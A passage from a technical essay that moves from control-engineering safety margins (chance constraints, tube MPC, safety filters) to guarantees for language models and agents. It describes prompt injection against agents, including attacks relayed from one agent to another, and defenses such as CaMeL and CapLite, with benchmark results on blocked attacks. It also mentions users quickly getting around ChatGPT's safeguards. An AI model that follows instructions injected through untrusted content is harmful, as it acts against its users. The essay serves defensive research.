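With the stricter limit, the tube controller's cost was twice that of the other controller, since the tube keeps the reactor farther from the limit than necessary. This is partly because the tube's size comes from Markov's inequality, a loose bound that uses only an average. So with the same allowed failure rate, the choice of method changed the cost by up to a factor of two, and the better method depended on the number of limits.

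### Setting the margin from samples

An engineer can use recorded or simulated disturbances instead of assuming a distribution. In the scenario approach, the engineer draws N of them at random and looks for the best plan that respects the limit in all N cases. The question is how large N must be for the plan to work on disturbances the engineer has not seen.

The simplest case has only one number to choose, such as a single margin. A margin that is too small, so that errors exceed it more than a fraction ε of the time, survives N independent samples with probability less than (1−ε)^N. The engineer picks a small number β and draws enough samples to bring (1−ε)^N below it, which takes

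N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

For ε = 5% and β = one in a million, the requirement is 270 samples. With the same β, lowering ε to one in a million raises it to 13.8 million. A very low failure rate may therefore need only a slightly wider margin but more evidence than anyone can collect.

With d numbers to choose, *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) gives a sufficient sample size of

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d − 1).

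The formula applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. In these problems, at most d of the samples determine the best plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. For d = 10, ε = 5% and β = one in a million, the formula gives 913 samples. Reducing ε to 1% raises this to 4,564. With ε still at 5%, reducing β to one in a billion raises the number only from 913 to 1,189, because β appears inside a logarithm.

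ε is the probability with which the finished plan is allowed to fail. β is the probability of drawing what *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) calls a "bad" set of samples, in which case the plan could fail more often than ε allows.

A plan that stays within its limits for every sample is unnecessarily cautious, because the most extreme disturbance sets the margin. Drawing more samples and discarding the worst reduces this excess caution. Mammarella, Alamo and colleagues (2020) did this in *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* for six limits over eight planning steps, with ε = 5%. They simulated 2,448 sequences of disturbances and set each margin at the 60th largest error. By the same formula, 354 sequences would have been enough if they had used the largest error. About seven times as much simulation gave them a narrower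 margin under the same guarantee. Only 2.5% of the simulated errors reached or exceeded the margin, compared with the permitted 5%. This gap allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and it narrows as the number of samples grows.

### What a higher failure rate gains

A controller gets the full benefit of a chance constraint only if it fails as often as the constraint allows. Lorenzen, Allgöwer and colleagues (2014), in *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC*, simulated a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one direct voltage into another. One of its two state variables could exceed a limit with probability 20% at each step. An earlier method, which derived its margin from a region containing the whole error, exceeded the limit 14.4% of the time over the first six steps, so it was 5.6 percentage points more conservative than necessary. Lorenzen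 and colleagues calculated the margin for that one limit directly. Over 10,000 simulated runs, their controller used the full 20% and did better on the objective it was minimizing, though they do not report how much better.

Worst-case MPC never exceeded the limit in this example, while a controller that ignored the limit always exceeded it during the first three steps. In a second test, Lorenzen and colleagues limited both variables and the input. Their controller could start from a region 3.4 times as large as the one worst-case MPC could start from.

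*Learning to Satisfy Unknown Constraints in Iterative MPC* (Bujarbaruah, Vallon and Borrelli, 2020) varies ε, which here is the allowed probability of breaking any limit during an attempt. In its simulation, a controller repeats a ten-step task. Some of the limits are unknown at the start, and the controller learns them from earlier attempts. At ε = 0, its average cost was 4% higher than that of a controller given the true limits. The cost was 3% lower at ε = 30% and 7% lower at ε = 50%, because the learned limits lay partly beyond the true ones.

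The system failed much less often than the settings allowed. In 100 test runs, it failed once at ε = 30% and four times at ε = 50%. The cost reduction of 11 percentage points therefore came with a failure rate of about 4% in this test, well below the 50% allowed. The method certifies a failure rate by counting consecutive runs without a failure, using the same formula as for a single margin. At 99% confidence, 13 such runs are enough to certify 30%, and a system that fails 1% of the time will usually complete 13 in a row. The stated ε therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as on how risky the controller was.

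Building climate control has the most practical results. The controller uses a weather forecast to set the heating, cooling and blinds, and errors in the forecast are the disturbance. In *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts*, Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012) measured discomfort in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree Celsius outside the comfort range. They estimated that European standards would tolerate about 70 kelvin-hours per year. In a simulated office in Lugano, reducing discomfort from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours per year required 10% more energy.

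Ignoring forecast errors is a poor way to save energy. In the same study, an ordinary MPC that treated every forecast as correct went well over 70 kelvin-hours, while the chance-constrained controller stayed under 70 in all six offices with similar or lower energy use. An engineer can reduce the ordinary controller's violations by giving it a narrower comfort range. But *Energy Efficient Building Climate Control using Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues, 2010) plots energy use against violations for one simulated January, and the chance-constrained controller offered the better tradeoff. It is also easier to adjust, because ε is a single setting with a clear meaning.

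*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) reports a similar pattern in experiments with a newer method. The controller allowed average comfort violations of 5%, a level a European standard suggests, and used 11% to 30% less energy than a conservative default controller in four cases. The two controllers may have differed in more than their margins, so the 5% allowance may not explain the whole saving.

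### How the tuning goes wrong

The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong about rare failures. An engineer who sets a margin of 4.75σ expects one failure in a million. If the mean and variance are right but the distribution isn't Gaussian, the true rate could be as high as 1/(1 + 4.75²), or 4.2%. A mistake about σ alone does less harm, but it also matters most when the allowed failure rate is low. If σ is 25% larger than the engineer thinks, a nominal failure rate of 5% becomes 9.4%, while a nominal one in a million becomes about 72 in a million.

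The decision itself can also change the distribution. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the disturbances depend on the plan in use. With the current plan held fixed, the usual scenario guarantee applies to the disturbances that occur under that plan, but switching to the new plan may change them. For example, an engineer might record a cart's errors at low speed, conclude that a small margin is enough, and then use the extra room to drive faster, which makes the errors larger.

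A margin that relies on forecast errors cancelling out can be too small if the errors are correlated. Suppose a building accumulates 24 hourly forecast errors, each with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 4.9σ, and a 1% failure rate requires a margin of 11.4σ. If the forecast is wrong by the same amount all day, their sum has a standard deviation of 24σ, and the same margin fails 32% of the time. Real forecast errors fall between these extremes. In both of their studies, Oldewurtel and colleagues fitted a model in which part of each hour's forecast error carries over to the next.

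Correlation also changes what a failure rate means for many machines. If a thousand machines fail independently at a rate of 0.1%, about one is failing at any time, on average. If they all share a faulty sensor design, the average may be the same, but all thousand could fail together.

A controller can also exceed its allowed failure rate in operation even if every prediction meets it, because disturbances can carry the system to a state from which no plan meets the original limit. Mammarella and colleagues state that their 5% bound applies to the predictions, not to the system's behavior in operation. They made the tightened limits soft, penalizing violations rather than forbidding them, so that their controller always had a plan. They then simulated 2,614 runs of 20 steps from random starting states, and 40% to 53% of the runs broke a limit at least once, depending on the size of the penalty.

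Those percentages look worse than they are. Even with a true failure rate of 5% at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of runs would have at least one failure. The violations were also small. With the penalty that reduced the share of runs with a violation to 40%, the total excess over all limits during a run was about 0.05 or less in roughly 95% of runs. For comparison, the limits on the two state variables were 2 and 3. With much heavier penalties, the total that roughly 95% of runs stayed within rose to about 0.3. Mammarella and colleagues could establish this only by simulating the complete system, and they used those simulations to choose the penalty.

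The newer building controller adjusts its margin during operation in response to the violations that occur, and in the experiments its average violations matched the limit the researchers had set. This works when failures are frequent enough to count and minor enough to learn from. At a permitted rate of one in a million, the controller would have almost no failures to learn from, and the first might be the accident the margin was meant to prevent.

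## Lowering the cost without weakening the guarantee

Allowing more failures improves performance but weakens the guarantee. Engineers can often recover performance while keeping the whole guarantee by removing safety margin that the guarantee doesn't require.

In the tube calculation for x⁺ = x + u + w, the feedback K = −0.5 required a margin of 0.2. Half of it came from real uncertainty about the next disturbance, and half from a loose approximation, the poorly chosen feedback. The plan was also needlessly cautious on the first step. It moved the system by only 0.4, although the full input of 0.5 plus the worst push of 0.1 would have taken the system only to 0.6, well short of its limit of 1.

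### Learning how large the disturbances are

Part of what engineers call a disturbance is uncertainty about the machine itself, which data can reduce. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a set of all the models that could be true. After each step, it discards any model whose prediction differs from the measured state by more than the largest permitted disturbance.

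Suppose the next state is x + bu + w, where b is between 0.8 and 1.2 and w is at most 0.1 in magnitude. An engineer who assumes b = 1 and applies an input of 0.5 must allow for an error of 0.1 from b and another 0.1 from w. If the system starts at 0 and this input moves it to 0.65, the input contributed at least 0.55, so b is at least 1.1. The engineer can then assume b = 1.15, which reduces the error from b to at most 0.025 for the same input and the total allowance from 0.2 to 0.125.

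The hard guarantee still holds because the true model always passes the test. If an update leaves the controller without a plan, the controller uses a robust backup. But the guarantee depends on the disturbance bound of 0.1, which the method never revises. If real disturbances can reach 0.15, the controller may discard the true model and keep a false one.

A measurement of 0.5 would not have ruled anything out, so this kind of learning works best when disturbances sometimes come close to their bound. Morozov, Lusk and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Performance Analysis of Adaptive Dynamic Tube MPC* on a real pendulum with two propellers on its arm and an uncertain amount of air drag. As the arm swung back and forth, the controller reduced the uncertainty by 89% on average. The average top speed rose from about 8 to 14.5 radians per second (rad/s), close to the limit of 15. A controller that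 did not learn, but had a similarly low bound on the drag, reached 13.1 rad/s, so most of the gain came from knowing the drag, whether or not the controller learned it itself.

The controller in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) starts with a conservative set of disturbances and discards those that contradict known physical constraints, so it needs only a small amount of data during operation.

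Learning the disturbance set from observed disturbances is riskier. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated a vehicle following another at a fixed distance. Their method starts with a set that is certainly large enough and shrinks it to fit the disturbances seen so far. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because a larger disturbance may not have happened yet. With 95% confidence, a new disturbance falls outside the learned set at most 17.4% of the time after 100 samples, 1.7% after 1,000 and 0.17% after 10,000.

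Those rates apply to each step, so at 1.7%, a run of 50 steps could have a 58% chance of including at least one such disturbance. The bound is probably pessimistic, since the controller always had a plan in 100 test runs at each sample size, but the engineer no longer has a hard constraint.

### Better tubes

The spacecraft's box-shaped tube left room for combinations of errors that could not occur. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (Villanueva, Müller and Houska, 2022) lets the computer choose the tube's shape at every step from a family of flat-faced solids. The controller picks a separate input for each corner and blends these inputs for the points in between. If the corners stay within the limits, so does everything between them. A tube that keeps one shape is a special case of this method, so the flexible tube is never more conservative than a fixed one.

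In an example with three state variables, going from 26 to 124 faces cut the volume of the region in which the controller could hold the system by about two thirds, or roughly 30% in each direction. The number of corners rose from 48 to 336. The largest part of the calculation grows with the number of faces times the number of corners, so the computer had about 33 times as many conditions to check for each planned step.

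Badalamenti, Mulagaleti and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection*, reduce this burden by restricting what the computer may change while the system runs. They report little added computing time on a system with ten state variables. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends flexible tubes to some nonlinear systems, but lists the balance between conservatism and computing time as future work.

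An engineer can also do the hard calculation in advance. In tube MPC, the engineer normally chooses the feedback first and then works out the margins it requires. In *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022) instead search for the feedback that makes the margins smallest, which is what changing K from −0.5 to −1 did by hand. Their controller needs about as much computing in operation as ordinary tube MPC.

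In simulations of masses on springs, it worked from more starting states than tube MPC. Where both controllers worked, their running costs were within 0.5% of each other, so almost all of the gain was a larger operating region. In one case the first version had a smaller region than tube MPC, because the smallest total tightening does not always leave the largest region. Parsi and colleagues fixed this by requiring that no margin exceed the one tube MPC would use.

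### Caution only near a limit

A tube of fixed width must be narrow enough for the part of the route with the tightest tolerance. On their pendulum, Morozov and colleagues compared a fixed tube with a dynamic one, whose width the controller chooses along with the path. The arm had to swing through two and a half turns, from hanging down to standing upright. It had to stay within 0.05 radians of its planned path for half a turn in the middle, within 0.1 radians for a quarter turn on either side, and within 0.2 radians elsewhere.

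A faster arm needs a wider tube. Drag grows with the square of speed, so a wrong estimate of drag pushes a fast arm farther off its path. Slowing from 10 to 7 rad/s cuts this error roughly in half.

The fixed-tube controller had to meet the 0.05 tolerance everywhere, and its top speed was 7.1 rad/s. The dynamic-tube controller slowed from 10 to 7 rad/s only near the restricted region and reached 12.6 rad/s elsewhere. Over ten trials, it took 31% less time and used 34% less control effort than the fixed-tube controller. It strayed farther from the planned path, by an average of 1.8 degrees compared with 0.8, but stayed within the limits.

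In a second test, the researchers added random pushes in the middle of the swing. The fixed-tube controller corrected just as forcefully in the rest of the swing, where it didn't need to, and used 46% more control effort than the dynamic one. This misplaced caution made the system slower and less stable, with the arm oscillating when it should have been still.

### A worst-case backup for an optimistic controller

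A controller can plan optimistically if a cautious backup can always take over. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) combines a chance-constrained controller with a backup that plans for the worst case.

At each step, the chance-constrained controller proposes an input. The computer predicts the next state and checks whether the backup would still have a plan under every possible disturbance. If so, it applies the proposed input. If not, or if the chance-constrained controller has no plan, it applies the backup's input.

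Suppose the backup has a safe plan now. An input that passes the check leads to a state where the backup has a safe plan again. The backup's own input does too, because a worst-case controller with a plan now will have one at the next step. The system therefore never reaches a state without a safe plan. This argument doesn't depend on the chance constraint's failure rate, ε, so the engineer can choose ε purely for performance.

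In the example with a single state, the backup has a plan from anywhere between −1 and 1. The check therefore only requires the predicted state to stay between −0.9 and 0.9, and a first step of 0.5 passes easily.

Brüdigam and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated system with two state variables, which started at −1.3 and 3.5. The controllers had to bring both to zero with little control effort. The first variable had to stay below 2.8, which it would exceed without control, and the input had to stay within ±0.2. The chance-constrained controller could break the state limit with probability 20%. The worst-case controller tightened the state limit in its plans from 2.8 to 1.72 and restricted planned inputs to between −0.018 and 0.025, about 11% of the real input range.

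The table shows averages over 100 runs of 80 steps. The cost adds up penalties for distance from the target and for control effort.

| Controller | Average cost | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 3,560 | 0 |
| Chance-constrained | 880 | 0.89 |
| Chance-constrained with worst-case backup | 1,130 | 0 |

Adding the backup removed every violation but raised the chance-constrained controller's cost by 28%. The combined controller's cost was still 68% lower than the worst-case controller's, because it used the cautious inputs only when the system came near its limit.

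This is one small simulation, and its noise specification is inconsistent. The paper gives each disturbance a variance of 0.06 (a standard deviation of 0.245) but caps disturbances at 0.07. With that standard deviation, a 20% failure rate requires a margin of 0.84 × 0.245, or 0.21. That is three times the largest possible disturbance, so the chance-constrained controller could not have broken the limit. If 0.06 is instead the standard deviation, the margin is 0.05 and violations become possible, so a misprint seems likely.

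The worst-case margins also look odd. Adding up the worst errors from the printed model, feedback and bound gives margins of about 0.63 on the state and 0.10 on the input, but the paper uses 1.08 and about 0.18. Either another number is wrong or the worst-case controller was much more cautious than necessary, in which case a better tube would have narrowed the gap between 3,560 and 1,130. These numbers affect the size of the saving but not the proof of safety.

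The timing of the switch matters. Iskender's spacecraft switched to its backup only when the tube controller could no longer find a plan, and that backup did not account for the corridor. Brüdigam and colleagues' rule switches while a safe plan still exists.

### Safety filters

Engineers call this kind of check a safety filter. It can supervise almost any controller, including one that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Some filters simulate the consequences of a proposed action. Others slow the system as it nears the edge of a known safe region, or calculate the largest safe region in advance and keep the system inside it.

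*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter reduces performance no more than the safety requirement itself does. A perfect filter overrides an action only if it could take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. Every safe action remains available, so a controller trained with the filter running can eventually do as well as the best controller that always meets the safety requirement. That controller may still do worse than one with no safety requirement.

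Perfect filters are hard to build because calculating exactly which states are safe becomes impractical above six state variables. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' experiments had more than 40 sensor readings. One of their filters used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, and it let some violations through. Another simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the resulting controllers performed as well as or better than ones trained without a filter.

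Adding a filter only after training can waste performance. A controller that takes no account of the filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides make the machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. (AI developers use a similar arrangement when they run costly safeguards only on requests that look risky, though without a proof behind the switch.)

### Checking whether the guarantee changed

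A reported saving may come from a better method or from a weaker guarantee. In *Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2024) report an average cost of 216 on a small linear system, 50% lower than the 435 for tube MPC. The tube controller had a hard guarantee, while the new controller is guaranteed, with 99.9999% confidence based on 500 sampled runs, to break a limit in a run with probability at most 6.3%.

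Neither controller broke a limit in 1,000 new runs. By the formula for certifying a single margin, this result puts the new controller's failure rate below 0.5% with 99% confidence, but only for disturbances drawn from the same distribution as those in the test runs. The tube's guarantee would hold even under a long series of the worst permitted disturbances, however rare they had been in testing. Zuliani and colleagues also tuned the controller's objective along with its margins, so the weaker guarantee may explain only part of the improvement.

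Trading a hard guarantee for a probabilistic one can still be worthwhile. On a simulated quadrotor drone, a tube controller, which gives a hard guarantee, worked only after the model uncertainty was reduced from ±20% to ±11.5% and the noise was removed. A controller with a probabilistic guarantee faced the full uncertainty and noise, had a 6% lower control cost, and broke no limits in 1,000 runs. If the drone will meet those harsher conditions, the probabilistic guarantee is better than a hard one that covers only milder conditions.

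A fair test of a method keeps the disturbances and the guarantee fixed and changes only the controller, as Parsi and colleagues did. When the guarantees differ, the percentages may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues' 1.7% applies to each step, while the 6.3% applies to a whole run, so the lower figure is not necessarily stricter.

### The cost that remains

Even with an exact disturbance set, an ideal tube and caution only near the limits, a hard guarantee still reduces capability. Villanueva and colleagues give an example with four state variables, one of which always equals the latest disturbance, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Even the best possible tube, which their method finds, has to span that whole range, because no controller can cancel a disturbance before it happens.

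In the single-state system, the smallest possible margin is the 0.1 that remained with K = −1. The engineer can reduce it further only by making the disturbance smaller, perhaps by shielding the machine from the wind or by measuring more often so that less error builds up between corrections. Otherwise, the engineer must either leave that margin unused or let the system sometimes break its limit.

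## Hard guarantees for language models and agents

The 0.1 margin that no controller could remove came from a disturbance whose maximum size the engineer knew. Every guarantee so far has depended on such knowledge. The engineer had a model of how the system moves, bounds on the disturbances, a state that sensors could measure and a limit written as a formula. Chance constraints also required disturbances that did not change in response to the controller. A language model meets none of these conditions fully. Engineers can still get a hard guarantee for some agents (language models that use tools such as email or a web browser) by enforcing the limit in ordinary software outside the model. Researchers have measured how many fewer tasks agents complete as a result.

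### The assumptions one at a time

The developer of a language model knows its dynamics only in the sense that anyone with the weights can repeat every step of its calculation. Nobody has an equation like x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w that predicts the model's answer to a new question without running it. An answer also does good or harm only when someone reads it or a tool acts on it, and the developer can't predict those effects from the weights alone.

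For a language model, the disturbances are texts the developer did not foresee, such as an odd request or a web page that an agent opens. In the systems used for the tube calculations, halving a disturbance halves its effect, so limiting the disturbance limits the error. Text has no comparable measure of size, because changing one word can reverse an answer. The set of all possible inputs is easy to define but far too large to plan for.

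A model's state is in one respect easier to measure than the cart's, since software can record every word the model has read and every number inside it. But these records are hard to interpret. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking the rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the model.

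The limit itself is also hard to write down, because whether advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Narrower limits are easier to write down. For example, a few lines of code can express the rule that an agent may not send money to an account the user did not name.

Finally, unlike the wind in the cart example, some users search for the system's weak points. This undermines a chance constraint, whose failure rate holds only for disturbances from a fixed distribution, but not a hard constraint, whose proof already covers the worst disturbance in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

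Developers therefore rely on testing, which gives weaker assurance than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues' simplest example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the formula for certifying a single margin, the test supports that claim with about 63% confidence. Reaching 95% takes three million miles without an intervention, and both figures assume that other drivers don't start behaving differently around the car.

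### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to supply the missing pieces. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Tube MPC has all three: the equation for x⁺ with its disturbance set W, the limits X and U, and the proof that the error never leaves Z.

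The paper ranks world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects. It ranks specifications from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Engineers already write narrow specifications, such as collision rules for robots.

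People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This treats people as a bounded disturbance and could leave the system with as few permitted actions as the robot in the crowd.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written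 by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

In the original paper, Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the complaint that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per step, a system proved safe for 100 steps will stay safe with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

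The point about assumptions is sound, but as Hatfield-Dodds objected, someone still has to check them. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous system would have to predict only what matters to its own plan, while the verifier's model must cover every effect relevant to the specification. Better theorem provers would help the verifier but would not make its model match the world more closely. The proposal is therefore most promising for systems with narrow jobs and limits that engineers can write down.

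### Bounding an average

Other researchers keep the language model as it is and settle for a statistical guarantee. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. One learned score, r, measures helpfulness and another, c, measures harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defines the training goal as the highest average r that keeps average c at or below a threshold d.

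The constraint applies to the average, so a single answer can far exceed the limit. Suppose c runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible) and the limit d is 0.01. A model that gives 99 harmless answers for every maximally harmful one meets the constraint.

Plain Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that even average harm stays within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test on data held back from training, and a model is released only if it passes. The released model meets the limit on average harm with high probability. That probability is like 1 − β in the scenario approach, and is not the probability that a given answer is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the constraint to every version of the model that runs during training, including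 altered versions used only to collect feedback.

These guarantees are only as reliable as the learned harm score. The 2025 method produced models that were both more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF's, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability is lost in exchange for the extra assurance.

Conformal risk control sets a filter around a finished model. *CARE* (2026) uses it to limit invented claims in medical summaries. The developer chooses a threshold λ, where a higher λ means a stricter filter, and measures the loss on n examples. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the filter gets stricter. The developer then picks the smallest λ for which

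(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. The added 1 counts the unseen case as a complete failure. If each example either passes or fails, up to 49 of 999 examples can fail when ε is 5%. When ε is one in a million, the developer needs 999,999 examples with no failures.

This method works without knowing the model's internals, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) emphasizes, but it assumes that the new case and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Users who search for failures break this assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that drift or change suddenly, and in its simulations the risk stayed within the required limit. But an attacker can choose inputs unlike any of the examples, which is harder to allow for than drift.

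An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate on one topic. For example, a 5% overall rate could mean 50% on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite data, and that filtering too aggressively makes the output less useful.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

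Defenses against prompt injection come closest to a hard constraint with a measured loss of capability. In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in an email or web page as an instruction from the user. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a design called CaMeL that prevents such text from adding actions to the agent's plan.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a plan that finds Bob's email address in a channel and sends him a message. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second language model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted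 readers. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. Text in the channel might change the address, but it can't add a step to the program. A rule can also refuse any address from an untrusted source.

This design avoids most of the problems with language models. The interpreter is ordinary code with known behavior, it can read the labels exactly, and the limit can be written in a few lines. The disturbance set is every text that could appear in the untrusted sources, however cleverly written. The set doesn't need a size bound because the proof doesn't depend on how the second model responds.

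In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how many ordinary tasks agents complete with and without CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, so that a coordinating agent passes parts of each task to specialized agents. They did not enable any rules about data, so the figures cover only the guarantee that untrusted text cannot change an agent's plan.

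| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The stronger models lost much less. Fable 5's completion rates cover only the 45 tasks without refusals, of which it completed three fewer. On all 97 tasks, with refusals counted as failures, its completion rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6%.

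GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points with CaMeL and gained no measurable protection, because none of the 949 attacks had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition found weaknesses in every leading model tested. The argument for accepting the loss therefore depends on attacks outside the benchmark, just as a tube's value depends on disturbances that were rare or absent in testing.

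Smaller models lose more capability under strict safety constraints. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several designs on 15 open models, most of them small, using the original AgentDojo and CaMeL's data rules.

| Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
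| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that decides what to allow, so its mistakes can let attacks through. In CaMeL, the model writes the program, and its mistakes mostly make tasks fail. With one model, 68% of the programs would not run. CapLite derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, CapLite commits to every action that will change something, and it requires each recipient, amount or destination to appear in the user's request.

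CaMeL used 3.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CapLite used 39% fewer. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, regenerating it after errors and calling the second model.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the plan must anticipate what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could complete undefended, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five, though the 57% assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. The design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A version of FIDES, a Microsoft design that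 consults the planning model again at each step, added 29.6 times as many.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's guarantee concerns actions and data, and is much narrower than a guarantee that an agent does no harm. CaMeL assumes the user is trustworthy, so it doesn't block a user's harmful requests, and the planning model can still misinterpret an honest one. Even CapLite doesn't protect the text of messages or the agent's final answer.

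Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned branches the agent follows. This matters most for agents that use a screen. A rule can limit who receives an email, but it is harder to write one for a click, which might log in or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore used no data rules and tried two other checks on what the agent reads from the screen, but neither was reliable.

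Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. One agent may put untrusted data into a message that the next agent treats as its user's request. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, every attack that still succeeded under CaMeL worked this way. Their solution sends such data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't see. This reduced successful attacks to zero for all five models. It lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73.2% to 66.0% but didn't change Fable 5's.

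The software must also match the proof. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the language's flexible features prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the interpreter can miss a dependency when an untrusted condition determines a value indirectly.

### What carries over from control engineering

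The spacecraft's guarantee required little extra fuel because it mostly removed speeds the spacecraft didn't need. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, found a similar pattern when they applied data rules to a basic GPT-4o agent. The agent completed about as many travel tasks as before (73% compared with 70%), since many of those tasks use tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text. But its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%.

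Some of the capability that agents lose under strict rules can be recovered. A basic agent completed 75% of office tasks without rules and 37% with them. Costa and colleagues' FIDES keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's view until the model needs it, so fewer later actions break the rules. It completed 59% of the tasks under the same rules, which means that more than half of the basic agent's loss came from restricting the agent more than the rules required. A stronger planning model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

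Foerster and colleagues recovered even more by improving the planner's instructions and giving it a way to check what is on the screen. On 60 tasks, the share completed within three attempts rose from 18% to 58%, and untrusted text still could not add an action.

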